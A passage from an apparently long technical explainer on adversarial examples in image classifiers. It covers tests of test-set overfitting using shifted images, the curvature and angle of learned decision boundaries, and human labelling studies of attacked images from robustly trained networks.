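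The researchers first applied the test to VGG16's training set, on which the network certainly depended. When the attack chose the shift that produced the most confident mistake, the test used all 1,271,167 training images and rejected independence with 99.9994% confidence. It did not reject independence when the attack chose the smallest shift that fooled the network, or a random shift. Choosing the most confident mistake works better partly because the attack moves several photographs onto the same misclassified image, which lowers the weight of the new errors and raises the weight of the original ones.

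On the ImageNet test set, the p-value for VGG16 was 0.96. For ResNet50, the researchers averaged 120 training runs and got a p-value of 1. They found no evidence that either network had overfitted to the test set.

### Low power or no overfitting?

An early version of the paper, from March 2019, called a similar ImageNet result strong evidence that the network had not overfitted. The final version is more cautious, noting that the test also failed to detect dependence on the training set when the researchers used samples of it about as large as the test set. If the test can't detect direct training on a sample of that size, its failure to detect overfitting to the test set is weak evidence that there was none.

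The p-value formula gives a rough idea of how weakly the shifts expose overfitting. The standard deviation of the differences isn't stated, but if it was 0.25, the gap on the full training set was only about 0.12 percentage points. Values between 0.1 and 0.4 give gaps between 0.05 and 0.19 points. On the 50,000 images of the test set, the gap would need to be about 0.36 points to give a p-value of 0.05. Years of choosing designs by their test scores should produce a smaller gap than training directly on the images, so the overfitting test probably had little chance of detecting it.

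Direct measurements suggest that overfitting to the test set can be very small. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately chose training settings, such as the learning rate, by their test scores. For each of eight network designs, they tried 30 random combinations of settings and compared the one that scored best on the test set with the one that scored best on separate validation data. They repeated this 30 times with different splits of the CIFAR-10 images.

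Choosing on the test set raised measured accuracy by an average of only 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points, depending on the design, and did not change the order of the eight designs. On a test set of 10,000 images, the shift test would need a gap of about 0.9 points, again assuming a standard deviation of 0.25, so it would almost certainly have missed the small effect that Fregonara and colleagues measured.

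The effect can be larger. On three language tasks with much less data, Fregonara and colleagues found average increases of 0.2 to 2.8 points. They also used random search, in which one result doesn't influence the next choice, so researchers who learn from each test score could overfit more.

Werpachowski and colleagues give two reasons to expect little overfitting on ImageNet. The test set is large, which makes it hard to overfit by hand. Training was also expensive until shortly before their study, so researchers had developed relatively few model designs, often to make good use of the available hardware.

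Researchers built ImageNet-v2, a new test set, by following the original ImageNet procedure. Models were 11 to 14 points less accurate on it than on the original test set. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the drop to a statistical bias in how the replication matched the quality of the original images. Correcting for this bias left 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. Overfitting could account for some of that remainder, but so could other differences between the two sets.

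Overfitting may be absent because successful designs are simple to describe. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, estimate overfitting from the amount of information needed to explain a model to an expert who has been asleep since the test set was created. If a short description is enough, few models could have been described that briefly, so accidents of the test set could have had little influence on the choice. This approach needs no adversarial examples and no assumptions about how likely an altered photograph is.

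Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested the idea with AI research agents. One agent searched for a good model using scores on a validation set. Another summarised the resulting strategy in at most 64 tokens (word fragments). A fresh agent then tried to reproduce the model from the summary and the training data alone. Across eight datasets, even summaries of 32 tokens largely preserved performance.

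The researchers also made the agents overfit by giving them access to the validation data and telling them to maximise the validation score above all else. For 38 of the 102 recorded improvements, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. These gains disappeared when a fresh agent worked from a short summary, as the explanation predicts.

This reassurance may not extend to benchmarks that return many scores at once. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies repeated submissions to such benchmarks. With a fixed number of criteria, the test-set size needed for reliable results grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria also grows, even slowly, the required size can grow roughly with the square root of the number of submissions. For 10,000 submissions, the logarithm is about 9 and the square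 root is 100. The paper also describes simple attacks on four language-model benchmarks, which give practical reason to doubt that reuse is always safe.

The absence of serious overfitting on ImageNet is plausible mainly because of the other evidence. The p-values of 0.96 and 1 add little support.

### The withdrawn CIFAR-10 result

The March 2019 version had also reported strong evidence of overfitting on CIFAR-10. Single training runs of a VGG-like network were inconclusive, but averaging 1,250 runs gave a p-value of 0.028. A Wide Residual Network gave 0.024 with 125 runs. As a check, the researchers tested the VGG-like network on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that could not have influenced its design, and got a p-value of about 0.7. But CIFAR-10.1 has only 2,000 images, and random 2,000-image subsets of the original test set gave similar values, so the comparison couldn't show whether the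 higher p-value reflected an absence of overfitting or just the smaller test set.

The final version omits the CIFAR-10 result. It excludes CIFAR-10 and the MNIST digits from the method because their images are centred or nearly so. If the main object is usually in the middle, a shifted image is less likely than the original, and the simple counting rule gives errors the wrong weight. For example, if a shifted image is half as likely as the single image that the attack moved onto it, an error on it should count as one third, but the rule counts it as one half. Sensitivity to unusual framing could then look like overfitting. Because the method was unsuitable for these images, the withdrawn p-values don't show that the networks were free of overfitting either.

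The NeurIPS 2019 reviewers of the paper by Werpachowski and colleagues disagreed about the shifts. One considered them too limited and probably unrealistic, and called the work "a bit premature" without more convincing attacks. Another replied that perturbations must stay realistic and that shifts are a good way to ensure this. A third particularly praised the CIFAR-10 finding, which the researchers later removed.

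The first reviewer's objection is hard to answer within the method. A stronger attack would probably make the test more sensitive, but researchers would also have to know how likely each altered photograph was. Changing individual pixels fools networks much more often than shifting the image, but cameras may almost never record the resulting patterns. If so, the correct weights are close to zero, and the test fails for the same reason it did at ε = 100 in the artificial experiment.

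### A later use without the weights

Pavlitskaya, Oswald and Zöllner (2022), in *Measuring Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks using Adversarial Perturbations and Label Noise*, adapted the idea to overfitting on training data. They dropped the weights, since they weren't trying to estimate true error, and measured how fast accuracy on the training images fell as attacks grew stronger. This also let them use gradient attacks on photographs.

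They trained sixteen networks on CIFAR-10, eight based on VGG and eight on ResNet. The networks differed in size, number of training images, and whether training included measures against overfitting. The gap between training and validation accuracy, the usual sign of overfitting, ranged from 7 to 54 percentage points.

Attacks that shifted and rotated the images separated the networks best. One VGG network with a gap of 7 points lost at most 26 points of accuracy between one attack strength and the next, while another with a gap of 29 points lost up to 59. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues did not distinguish these two networks, because both lost up to 28 points.

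That comparison has a weakness because the measures against overfitting included training on shifted images and, for the VGG networks, rotated ones. Networks trained with these measures may have resisted the attacks because they had been trained on similar images, whether or not they overfitted less. But this can't explain all of the differences, since a VGG network that used the same measures with only 5,000 training images instead of 45,000 lost up to 51 points.

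Results for other networks show that an unweighted measure can mislead. Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained LeNet, a small image network, on two datasets. Its training and validation accuracy differed by only 0.6 points on MNIST but by 43 on CIFAR-10. Yet the largest drop caused by the shifts and rotations was 58 points on MNIST and 52 on CIFAR-10, so the network with almost no overfitting appeared slightly worse. MNIST digits are centred and mostly upright, so a network trained only on them may fail on shifted or rotated digits even if it classifies new, centred ones almost perfectly.

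## What carries over to the curved boundaries of deep networks

The angle between two flat boundaries is the same everywhere. A deep network's boundary is curved, so its normal vector changes from place to place, and the boundary between what people call a cat and what they call a dog is presumably curved too. The formulas for flat boundaries can therefore only hold close enough to a particular input that the curvature doesn't matter.

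### The tangent plane near one image

A network with several classes computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Let F(x) be the score of the correct class minus the score of one other class, so the learned boundary between these two classes is the set where F(x) = 0. Near an image x, a small perturbation δ changes this difference almost linearly:

F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + ∇F(x)·δ.

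The gradient ∇F(x) measures how fast F changes with each pixel value, and it takes the place of the weight vector w in a linear classifier. Setting the linear approximation of F at x to zero gives a plane whose normal is ∇F(x)/‖∇F(x)‖ and whose distance from x is F(x)/‖∇F(x)‖. With ten classes, each image has nine such planes, one for each competing class, and the distance to the nearest is an estimate of the learned margin.

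*Neural Expansion* (2026) gives a version that includes the error. In the direction of a unit vector d, the exact distance to the boundary is

(F(x) + R) / (−∇F(x)·d),

where R is the part of the change in F that the linear approximation misses. If F(x) is 2 and falls at a rate of 4 per unit of distance, the plane is 0.5 away. If R is 1, the real boundary is 0.75 away.

In many networks, R is exactly zero for short enough steps. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) explains that a network built from these units divides the input space into flat-sided tiles and is linear, apart from a constant, within each. If the nearest boundary point lies in the same tile as the image, the plane is exact. Otherwise, the slope can change wherever the path enters a new tile. The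 network's boundary consists of flat facets and bends only where they meet.

### How much bending is too much

Suppose an image has a learned margin of 1, the learned boundary is part of a sphere of radius 10, and the true boundary is flat. The steepest attack still needs a length of 1. But a score-preserving attack approaches the learned boundary at a slant, so it travels further and the curvature affects its length more. If θ is 20° at the nearest boundary point, the flat formula gives a length of 2.9. If the learned boundary curves around the image, the required length is only 2.3. If it curves away, the attack misses the sphere.

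Curvature can allow attacks that flat boundaries rule out. At θ = 0°, no score-preserving attack exists if both boundaries are flat, but one of length 4.4 succeeds if the learned boundary curves around the image.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, derived a condition under which results for flat boundaries still hold approximately. They fit the largest possible ball on each side of the boundary, touching it at a given point, and define the curvature κ as one over the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary. They then consider an attacker who can use only a random m-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input. If the boundary is flat and r is the distance to it, this attacker typically needs a perturbation of length r√(d/m). An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs one about ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker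 does. When m is in the hundreds or more, a similar estimate holds for curved boundaries if, roughly,

κr ≤ 0.2 · m/d.

A score-preserving attack excludes only one direction, so m/d is close to 1 and the radius of curvature must be at least about five times the distance. If the attacker is limited to a tenth of the dimensions, the radius must be about fifty times the distance. These figures apply to subspaces chosen at random, but the true normal is not a random direction.

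Fawzi and colleagues found that their estimates fitted trained image networks well, which suggests that the boundaries are fairly flat in random cross-sections. But *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows cross-sections of one network's boundary near a single image, some flat and some highly curved, depending on the directions used to draw them.

### Why nobody can compute the true normal

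Computing the learned normal takes one gradient calculation. The true normal can't be computed this way, because human judgement has no formula to differentiate. Asking people doesn't supply a gradient either, since if everyone calls a photograph a cat before and after a slight change to one pixel, the measured slope is zero. Useful answers would have to come from images near the true boundary, where people disagree, and those may be far from the photograph.

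Even the true margin is hard to estimate. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) reports no consistent perturbation length at which small photographs become ambiguous to people. A photograph of a ship altered by a Euclidean distance of 1.12 could pass for a car at first glance, while one of a horse altered by 1.2 was still clearly a horse.

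A line between two photographs of different classes crosses the true boundary somewhere. In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) compared such lines with attack paths. To estimate the normal at a point on the learned boundary, they located thousands of other boundary points very close to it and took the direction in which these points varied least. Attack paths crossed the learned boundary at closer to a right angle than lines between test images did. This is consistent with a learned normal that differs from the directions separating real images. But two photographs also differ in background, pose and lighting, so a line between them would usually cross even a perfect model's boundary at a slant.

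Another network could replace the human judge, but θ would then be the angle between two learned boundaries. Most studies of deep networks therefore measure something other than θ.

### Many directions lead to the boundary

Paiton and colleagues measured the learned boundary around 100 test images from CIFAR-10, ten from each class, all of which the networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the output, then the shortest one at right angles to the first, then the shortest at right angles to both, and so on until they had 50. The search can miss shorter perturbations, so the lengths are upper bounds.

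The search also had to keep every pixel value within its permitted range. Some earlier studies chose orthogonal directions first and then clipped out-of-range pixel values, which changes the angles. When Paiton and colleagues checked one such method on 100 digit images, no pair of directions remained exactly orthogonal.

The table shows how many of the 100 images a ResNet-50 network misclassified at each maximum perturbation length, calculated from its reported accuracies. The adversarially trained version had learned from images perturbed by up to 0.5.

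| Length | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

The distance to the boundary grew more slowly than the number of directions, and most of the increase came with the first few. The researchers also tried random combinations of them and usually found the boundary close by. These averages may make the boundary look closer than it is, because they leave out samples where it lay outside the permitted pixel range. Those could be as many as 60% of the samples for the ordinary network and 40% for the other.

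If the boundary between two classes were flat, the search would find only one direction, because any direction perpendicular to the normal runs parallel to the boundary. Nine flat boundaries would give at most nine directions, apart from effects of the pixel limits. The search found 50 for every image, so the learned boundary must bend within the distances searched.

These results also limit how much the unknown direction of the true normal can matter. At least one of any ten mutually orthogonal perturbations must be within about 18° of a right angle to that normal. For the ordinary network, all ten had a length of at most 0.5, so at least one moved the image no more than 0.16 toward the true boundary, if that boundary is locally flat. Every image tested therefore had a short attack that nearly preserved the true score, although we can't tell which of the ten it was.

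Paiton and colleagues measured curvature in networks with smooth units, because the facets of a ReLU network's boundary are flat. They examined 50 images and ten directions for each. The ordinary network's boundary tended to curve away from the image, and it was more curved in the directions that attacks use than in random ones. Adversarial training flattened the boundary and moved it further from the image. Changing the architecture had much less effect than changing the training method.

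The tangent plane approximates a flatter boundary more accurately, but it has to stay accurate over a longer range when the boundary is farther away. The condition of Fawzi and colleagues depends on the product of curvature and distance, so adversarial training could make the flat formulas either more or less reliable.

In *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) instead estimated the area of the learned boundary. They sampled points and counted the share that lay within a small distance of the boundary, which is roughly proportional to its area. In convolutional networks, a common design for images, a smaller area was associated with higher accuracy. In fully connected networks, the relationship varied between tasks. Area, like distance and curvature, is a property of the learned boundary alone, so measuring it doesn't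 give the angle between that boundary and the true one.

### The size of a class region

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compared the whole region that a network assigns to a class with photographs of that class. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network gave the class a probability above 90%. After collecting many such images, they calculated the variance λ along each of the sample's principal directions and combined these into an effective number of dimensions:

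(Σλ)² / Σλ².

The formula gives the full number of dimensions if the variance is equal in every direction, and a number close to 1 if nearly all of it lies in one direction. It produced the figure of 3,060 out of 3,072 dimensions for a standard CIFAR-10 network, and it gives about 10 for photographs from a single class. A second method, which compares distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs.

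The figure of 3,060 depends partly on how the images were sampled. Ordinary networks become confident after a tiny change to the noise, so the samples are little more than the noise they started from. This also means that almost any noise image is close to one that the network confidently labels "cat".

A simplified model shows why a region with more dimensions should be easier to reach. Suppose the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a space of D dimensions, where each pixel runs from 0 to 1. The expected squared distance to it from a random image is about

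(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The first term comes from the dimensions that the ellipsoid lacks. Each contributes 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The second term is the distance by which the ellipsoid falls short in its own dimensions. With D = 3,072, the squared distance is about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid and 50 for a full-dimensional one. (The formula alone gives about 11 for the second case, because it treats the stretched ellipsoid as a sphere.)

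A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7. The standard attack on CIFAR-10 changes each pixel by at most 8/255, so its Euclidean length can't exceed 1.74. The model therefore explains the direction of the effect but not how short real attacks are.

The researchers looked for the same effect in 18 networks whose accuracy under attack ranged from zero to over 70%. The more robust networks had class regions with fewer dimensions and farther from random images, although no network had been trained to shrink these regions. This is still a correlation, since adversarial training might cause both changes separately. One network with 43% robust accuracy had regions of about 1,400 to 3,000 dimensions. Even in the most robust networks, the regions averaged about 250 dimensions, and only the smallest, with around 80 to 140, produced samples that looked like a dog, horse or deer.

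We can't infer the angle of a region's boundary from its dimension, which measures the region's size. Even a linear classifier that has learned the true rule perfectly has full-dimensional regions. For example, ripe peaches fill half of the plane of softness and redness. The comparison shows a mismatch for images because people would reject most of what the network accepts.

The study's closest measurement to an angle compares the main directions in which photographs vary with the main directions in which a class region extends. The two sets of directions matched about as well as expected by chance for standard networks, and only slightly better for the most robust ones. But these directions run through the region, and the normal to its boundary may point in a different direction.

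### Boundaries that lie close to the data

Photographs fill only a thin part of the space of possible images, and researchers often picture them as lying on or near a *data manifold*, a surface with far fewer dimensions than that space. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes that a network's boundary runs close to this surface, with a shallow dimple below each cluster of one class and above each cluster of the other. In this model, an attack only has to leave the surface at a right angle and pass through the bottom of a dimple.

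They argue that training favours this shape because the network can use the many directions in which the data don't vary. A boundary can pass above one image and below its neighbour more easily than it can wind between them within the surface. In one experiment, the average distance from CIFAR-10 images to the boundary fell during the first rounds of training and then stayed about the same, as they expected.

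The model can also explain Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment in another way. In that experiment, a network learned from attacked images with the attacker's labels. The attack pushes birds to the "cat" side of the boundary and cats to the other side. A new network trained on these images has to put its boundary between the two groups, roughly where the old one was, so it also classifies ordinary cats correctly.

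To test whether attacks run at a right angle to the surface the data lie on, Shamir and colleagues divided the length of each attack by the length of its component along that surface. With artificial data on curved surfaces, the ratios were 18 and 33, compared with 4.9 for a random direction. With data on a flat surface, the ratio was 1, so the attacks stayed within the surface. For real images, they approximated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them.

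| Dataset | Ratio for attacks | Ratio for a random direction | Length of an attack kept on the surface, relative to an unrestricted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.7 | 7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.7 |

Attacks on real images leave the surface at a steep angle, but a random perturbation would too. The last column doesn't settle the question either, because confining an attack to a random subspace of the same size would lengthen it by about the amount in the middle column. The evidence that networks favour perpendicular directions is therefore strong for the artificial curved surfaces but weak for photographs.

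Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, later proved a result for flat data surfaces. Their network has one layer of trainable ReLU units, whose outputs it adds with fixed weights. Each training step changes a unit's weights by adding multiples of training inputs, so it can't alter the part of the weights that points away from the data. That part keeps its random starting value. If the data leave ℓ of the d dimensions unused and an input activates k of the m units, the gradient in the unused directions is, with high probability, at least

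√(kℓ / (2md)).

If half of the units are active and 90% of the dimensions are unused, this is about 0.47. The theorem also gives a single direction that can flip the output for any input on the surface, although how far the input must move varies.

The guarantee requires hundreds of unused dimensions for each unit, and its constants are large. If a quarter of the units are active and push against the current label, the guaranteed length is about 48 times the network's score, which is short only compared with very high-dimensional inputs. The proof also doesn't show that leaving the surface is the shortest route, so it is compatible with the flat-surface experiment of Shamir and colleagues, where the score changed much faster along the surface than away from it.

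Starting with smaller random weights reduces this vulnerability, as does a penalty that shrinks all weights at every step. In experiments with low-dimensional data, both changes made the boundary almost orthogonal to the data surface. On MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights made adversarial perturbations away from the surface much longer but hardly affected those within it.

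Testing these two kinds of attack separately can miss attacks that combine them. In *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) construct an example in which all the data lie on a line and belong to one class. The learned boundary is high above the line except at many narrow dips. Attacks along the line never succeed, and attacks straight up succeed only directly below a dip, which is 1% of the points when there are 100 dips. But a slanted attack can reach a nearby dip from anywhere on the line, so every point is vulnerable. They also prove that this can't happen when no perpendicular attack succeeds. For small enough radii, total risk is then at most the ordinary error plus the risk from attacks within the surface at twice the radius.

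### Orthogonal to the data or to the true boundary

A learned boundary orthogonal to the data surface is easy to confuse with one orthogonal to the true boundary, but in the simplest case the two have opposite effects on robustness. Take the point at (2, 0) again, with the vertical axis as the true boundary, and suppose that all the data lie along the horizontal axis. A learned boundary orthogonal to the data then coincides with the true one, and the steepest attack has to move the point a distance of 2 along the data to reach it. A learned boundary at 89° to the true one is only 1° from the data, as in boundary tilting, and an attack of length 0.035, almost perpendicular to the data, crosses it.

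With more dimensions, a learned boundary can be orthogonal to both the data plane and the true boundary. Suppose peaches vary in softness and redness but never in a third measurement, and only softness determines ripeness. A model that relies entirely on redness has a boundary orthogonal to the data plane, so changing the third measurement doesn't change its predictions. Its boundary is also orthogonal to the true one, and if softness and redness are unrelated, the model does no better than guessing.

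The data-manifold account gives a rough estimate of θ only if we also assume that people ignore every change perpendicular to the surface. The true normal then lies within the surface, and cos θ can't be larger than the share of the learned normal that also lies within it. Using the attack directions of Shamir and colleagues in place of the learned normals, θ is at least about 80° for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 74° for MNIST. A random direction would give a lower bound of 78° for CIFAR-10, so the high dimension of the images could account for most of this near-orthogonality. The estimate also depends on how well the autoencoder approximates the surface, which Shamir and colleagues say nobody can yet define precisely.

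## Attacks on robustly trained models that change what people see

Nobody can measure the angle θ between the learned and true boundaries for photographs, but people can report what they see in attacked ones. For flat boundaries, an attack of length ε in the model's steepest direction lowers the true margin by ε cos θ, so attacks of the same length should change the true label more often on a model with a smaller θ.

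Experiments on this compare adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones, on the assumption that adversarial training brings the learned boundary closer to human judgement. No one measures that closeness separately, so the results test the assumption together with the prediction that attacks on better-aligned networks change what people see.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) explain the prediction with a toy model from Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1. One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean αy and standard deviation 1, where α is small. The average of many weak features predicts the label well, even though each one alone is a poor predictor.

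With p = 0.9, d = 900 and α = 0.1, a standard model averages the weak features and ignores the strong one, while a robust model outputs the sign of the strong feature.

| | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 99.9% | 90% |
| Accuracy under attack, maximum-norm radius 0.2 | 0.1% | 90% |
| Average distance to the learned boundary, maximum norm | 0.1 | 1 |
| Average distance to the learned boundary, Euclidean norm | 3 | 1 |
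| Angle to the boundary x₁ = 0 | 90° | 0° |

A radius of 0.2 lets the attacker shift the average of every weak feature from 0.1 to −0.1, which reverses nearly all of the standard model's answers without changing the strong feature. Against the robust model, the same radius can only move the strong feature from 1 to 0.8. An attack on that model succeeds only if it reverses the strong feature's sign, which takes a radius above 1. If people judge the label by the strong feature alone, the steepest attack on the standard model never changes the true label, but every successful attack on the robust model does.

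That conclusion depends on which features people use. Addepalli and colleagues call the weak features spurious, but together they predict y better than the strong feature does. If the true label is instead the more likely value of y given all the features, the attack on the standard model usually changes that label, as the small texture change did in the earlier shape and texture example.

The robust model is robust only under the maximum norm. In Euclidean distance, its boundary is a third as far from an average input as the standard model's, because an attacker of the standard model has to spread a perturbation of limited length over 900 weak features.

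Tsipras and colleagues proved that accuracy and robustness conflict for every classifier in this setting. A model with ordinary error γ has accuracy of at most γp/(1 − p) under a maximum-norm attack of radius 2α. With p = 0.9, a model that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs is at most 9% accurate under attack.

### What attacked photographs look like

Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, perturbed a CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird until an adversarially trained network and an ordinary network each labelled it a ship. As the perturbation radius grew, the attack on the adversarially trained network gradually produced a recognisable ship, while the attack on the ordinary network left a noisy bird.

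They attribute the difference to two effects of adversarial training. For small perturbations, it approximately minimises

loss(x) + βε‖∇loss(x)‖,

where β sets the strength of the second term and the norm is the dual of the attacker's. The first term orients the boundary so that it separates the classes, and the second smooths the model by penalising steep gradients. So attacks on the two networks may look different partly because one network is smoother, and not only because its boundary has a better angle.

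Addepalli and colleagues also judged attacked CIFAR-10 images by eye. They considered a maximum-norm radius of 8/255 too small to change the class. At 16/255, some images attacked using a robust model looked partly like another class, and at 32/255 many had changed. Low-contrast pictures changed at smaller radii than high-contrast ones. Neither paper reports counts of viewers' answers, so the examples show that such changes happen but not how often.

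### Asking 119 people

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) counted people's answers. They took photographs of animals in nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab, and attacked them using four versions of the ResNet-50 network. One was trained normally, and the other three were trained adversarially with Euclidean radii of 1, 3 and 10. Each photograph had 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

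The researchers recruited 119 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, after screening them on a similar exercise. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen and nine labelled buttons, and participants could take as long as they liked to choose one. At least two people saw each picture, and the researchers corrected for careless answers, which they estimated from trials with simple blue shapes.

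When the attack targeted the network trained at radius 3, about 90% of people's answers at a radius of 30 no longer matched the original category. Attacks of the same size on the ordinary network changed very few answers. Random perturbations up to that size don't affect people's answers either, so the effect depended on the direction of the perturbation. To make as many errors as a second, similarly trained network, people still needed a perturbation about twice as large.

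The 90% figure has a weakness, because participants had to choose one of nine categories. If an attack had only made every picture unrecognisable, random guesses would have been wrong 89% of the time.

In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, the researchers chose a target category in advance and perturbed each picture toward it. With the robust network and a radius of 30, people chose the target 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Even if everyone who didn't see the target was guessing, about 55% of the answers must have come from people who saw it. Attacks on the ordinary network had no such effect, and neither did blending in a photograph of the target category by the same amount.

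The short viewing time probably doesn't explain the result, because in follow-up tests of the first kind of attack, the effect hardly changed between viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds. The targeted attacks also worked on photographs from the internet and social media, where people chose the target 55% of the time.

However, these perturbations were large by the standards of robustness tests. A length of 30 corresponds to a typical change of about 20/255 in each colour value, whereas the usual CIFAR-10 test allows at most 8/255. It is also ten times the radius used to train the network. Two unrelated photographs were typically about 130 apart, so the attacked picture was still much closer to its original than to most other images. The study strongly supports the prediction about direction, but it doesn't show how many labels change in a standard test.

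### Relabelling a standard robustness test

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated that number for CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They had trained the most robust CIFAR-10 model of the time, which classified 93.68% of ordinary test images correctly, and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, at a radius of 8/255. Under attack, it failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including 632 that it had misclassified even before the attack.

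Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of the 2,629 images and then the originals. They worked at home or in their offices over several days with no time limit, and marked their confidence in each answer as low or high. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

On average, the three people correctly labeled 64% of the attacked images they were shown. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also correctly label the other 7,371, since the model had, which gives an estimated human accuracy of 90.46% on the whole attacked test set. They attributed the remaining errors, about 10%, to attacked images that no longer fit their original labels.

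Only part of that gap comes from the attacks. Average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. People therefore labelled about 85% of the originals correctly if the drop is relative, or about 89% if it is in percentage points. At those rates, they would have mislabelled roughly 300 to 400 of these small, blurry photographs without the attacks. The attacks account for the other 560 to 660 errors, or around 6% of the test set. This could be slightly too high, because the raters saw each original only after its attacked version.

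The assumption about the 7,371 other images could push the estimate the other way, because some of them may also have stopped looking like their original class while the model kept its answer. Three raters who knew the study's purpose are also too few to establish what people in general would see.

### A new class or only a blur?

When people misclassify an attacked image, its true label hasn't necessarily changed. The attack might only have blended an animal into its background until nobody can identify it. Bartoldson and colleagues quote a comment that describes this kind of blending, along with changes to the picture's meaning.

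The researchers classed an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters, including GPT-4, gave the original label, or if one human rater did so with high confidence. They called about 284 (39%) of the 727 invalid images deceptive, because most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer as the model, and called the rest ambiguous.

If people had guessed at random among the nine wrong classes, most of them would have agreed with the model on only about 3% of images, so random guessing can't explain the deceptive group. But people are more likely to mistake an unclear cat for a dog than for a truck, so some of the agreement could come from blur that makes similar animals hard to tell apart. The targeted experiment by Gaziv and colleagues is better evidence that people saw new classes, because the researchers chose the target before anyone saw the picture.

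The objection is still right about many of the invalid images. About 443 were ambiguous, or 4.4% of the test set, while deceptive images made up 2.8%. Some may have been unclear before the attack, because the definition of validity doesn't depend on the answers for the original images. The share of images that clearly changed class is therefore considerably smaller than the 10% gap.

Ambiguous images still make robustness hard to measure. It makes little sense to mark a model wrong for failing to classify an image as a horse if people can't see a horse in it either. Addepalli and colleagues suggest that an ideal defence would not be required to give any particular output for such images.

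### How changed labels understate robustness

Because standard robust accuracy uses the original labels, a model that correctly reports a changed class gets marked wrong.

Suppose an attack produces 100 perturbed pictures, 10 of which now clearly show a different class. The table compares a perfect model with two others that correctly classify 70 of the 90 pictures whose class did not change.

| Model | Output for the 10 changed pictures | Score against original labels | Score against what the pictures now show | Score on the 90 unchanged pictures |
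|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | New class | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Model that follows the change | New class | 70% | 80% | 78% |
| Model that gets lost | Some third class | 70% | 70% | 78% |

The usual score understates the second model's accuracy on these pictures by ten percentage points. It doesn't understate the third model's accuracy, because that model is wrong by either label. Dropping the changed pictures is fairer than scoring them by their old labels, but it hides the difference between the two models.

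Bartoldson and colleagues dropped all 727 invalid images, which raised their model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. A more cautious correction would keep every image and, among the invalid ones, count the model as correct only on the 284 deceptive images, where it agreed with most of the people. That would raise the score to about 76.5%. The invalid images lowered the score by roughly 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on how one treats the ambiguous ones.

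Both corrections may be too generous, because they adjust the score only for the pictures that the attack produced, while robustness depends on every perturbation within the radius. A photograph whose attacked version has changed class may also have another version that fools the model and keeps its class, just as a shorter step fooled the peach classifier while the peach was still ripe. Researchers would have to search again using only label-preserving attacks before giving the model full credit for such a photograph. The researchers also looked for changed labels only among the model's failures, so their correction could only raise its score.

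Perturbations that change what people see also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a training image labelled "horse" that could pass for a dog after the perturbation, but ordinary adversarial training teaches the model to keep answering "horse".

Addepalli and colleagues tried to avoid this when training at radii up to 16/255. For some attacked images, they taught the model a mixture of its predictions for the original and for a more strongly attacked version, so its answer could shift as the picture changed. For others, they penalised the attack for altering the picture's appearance and taught the model to keep its prediction. They compared this with a version of the method that always taught the original prediction and had no such penalty:

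| | Always the original prediction | Prediction allowed to shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 77.2% | 80.2% |
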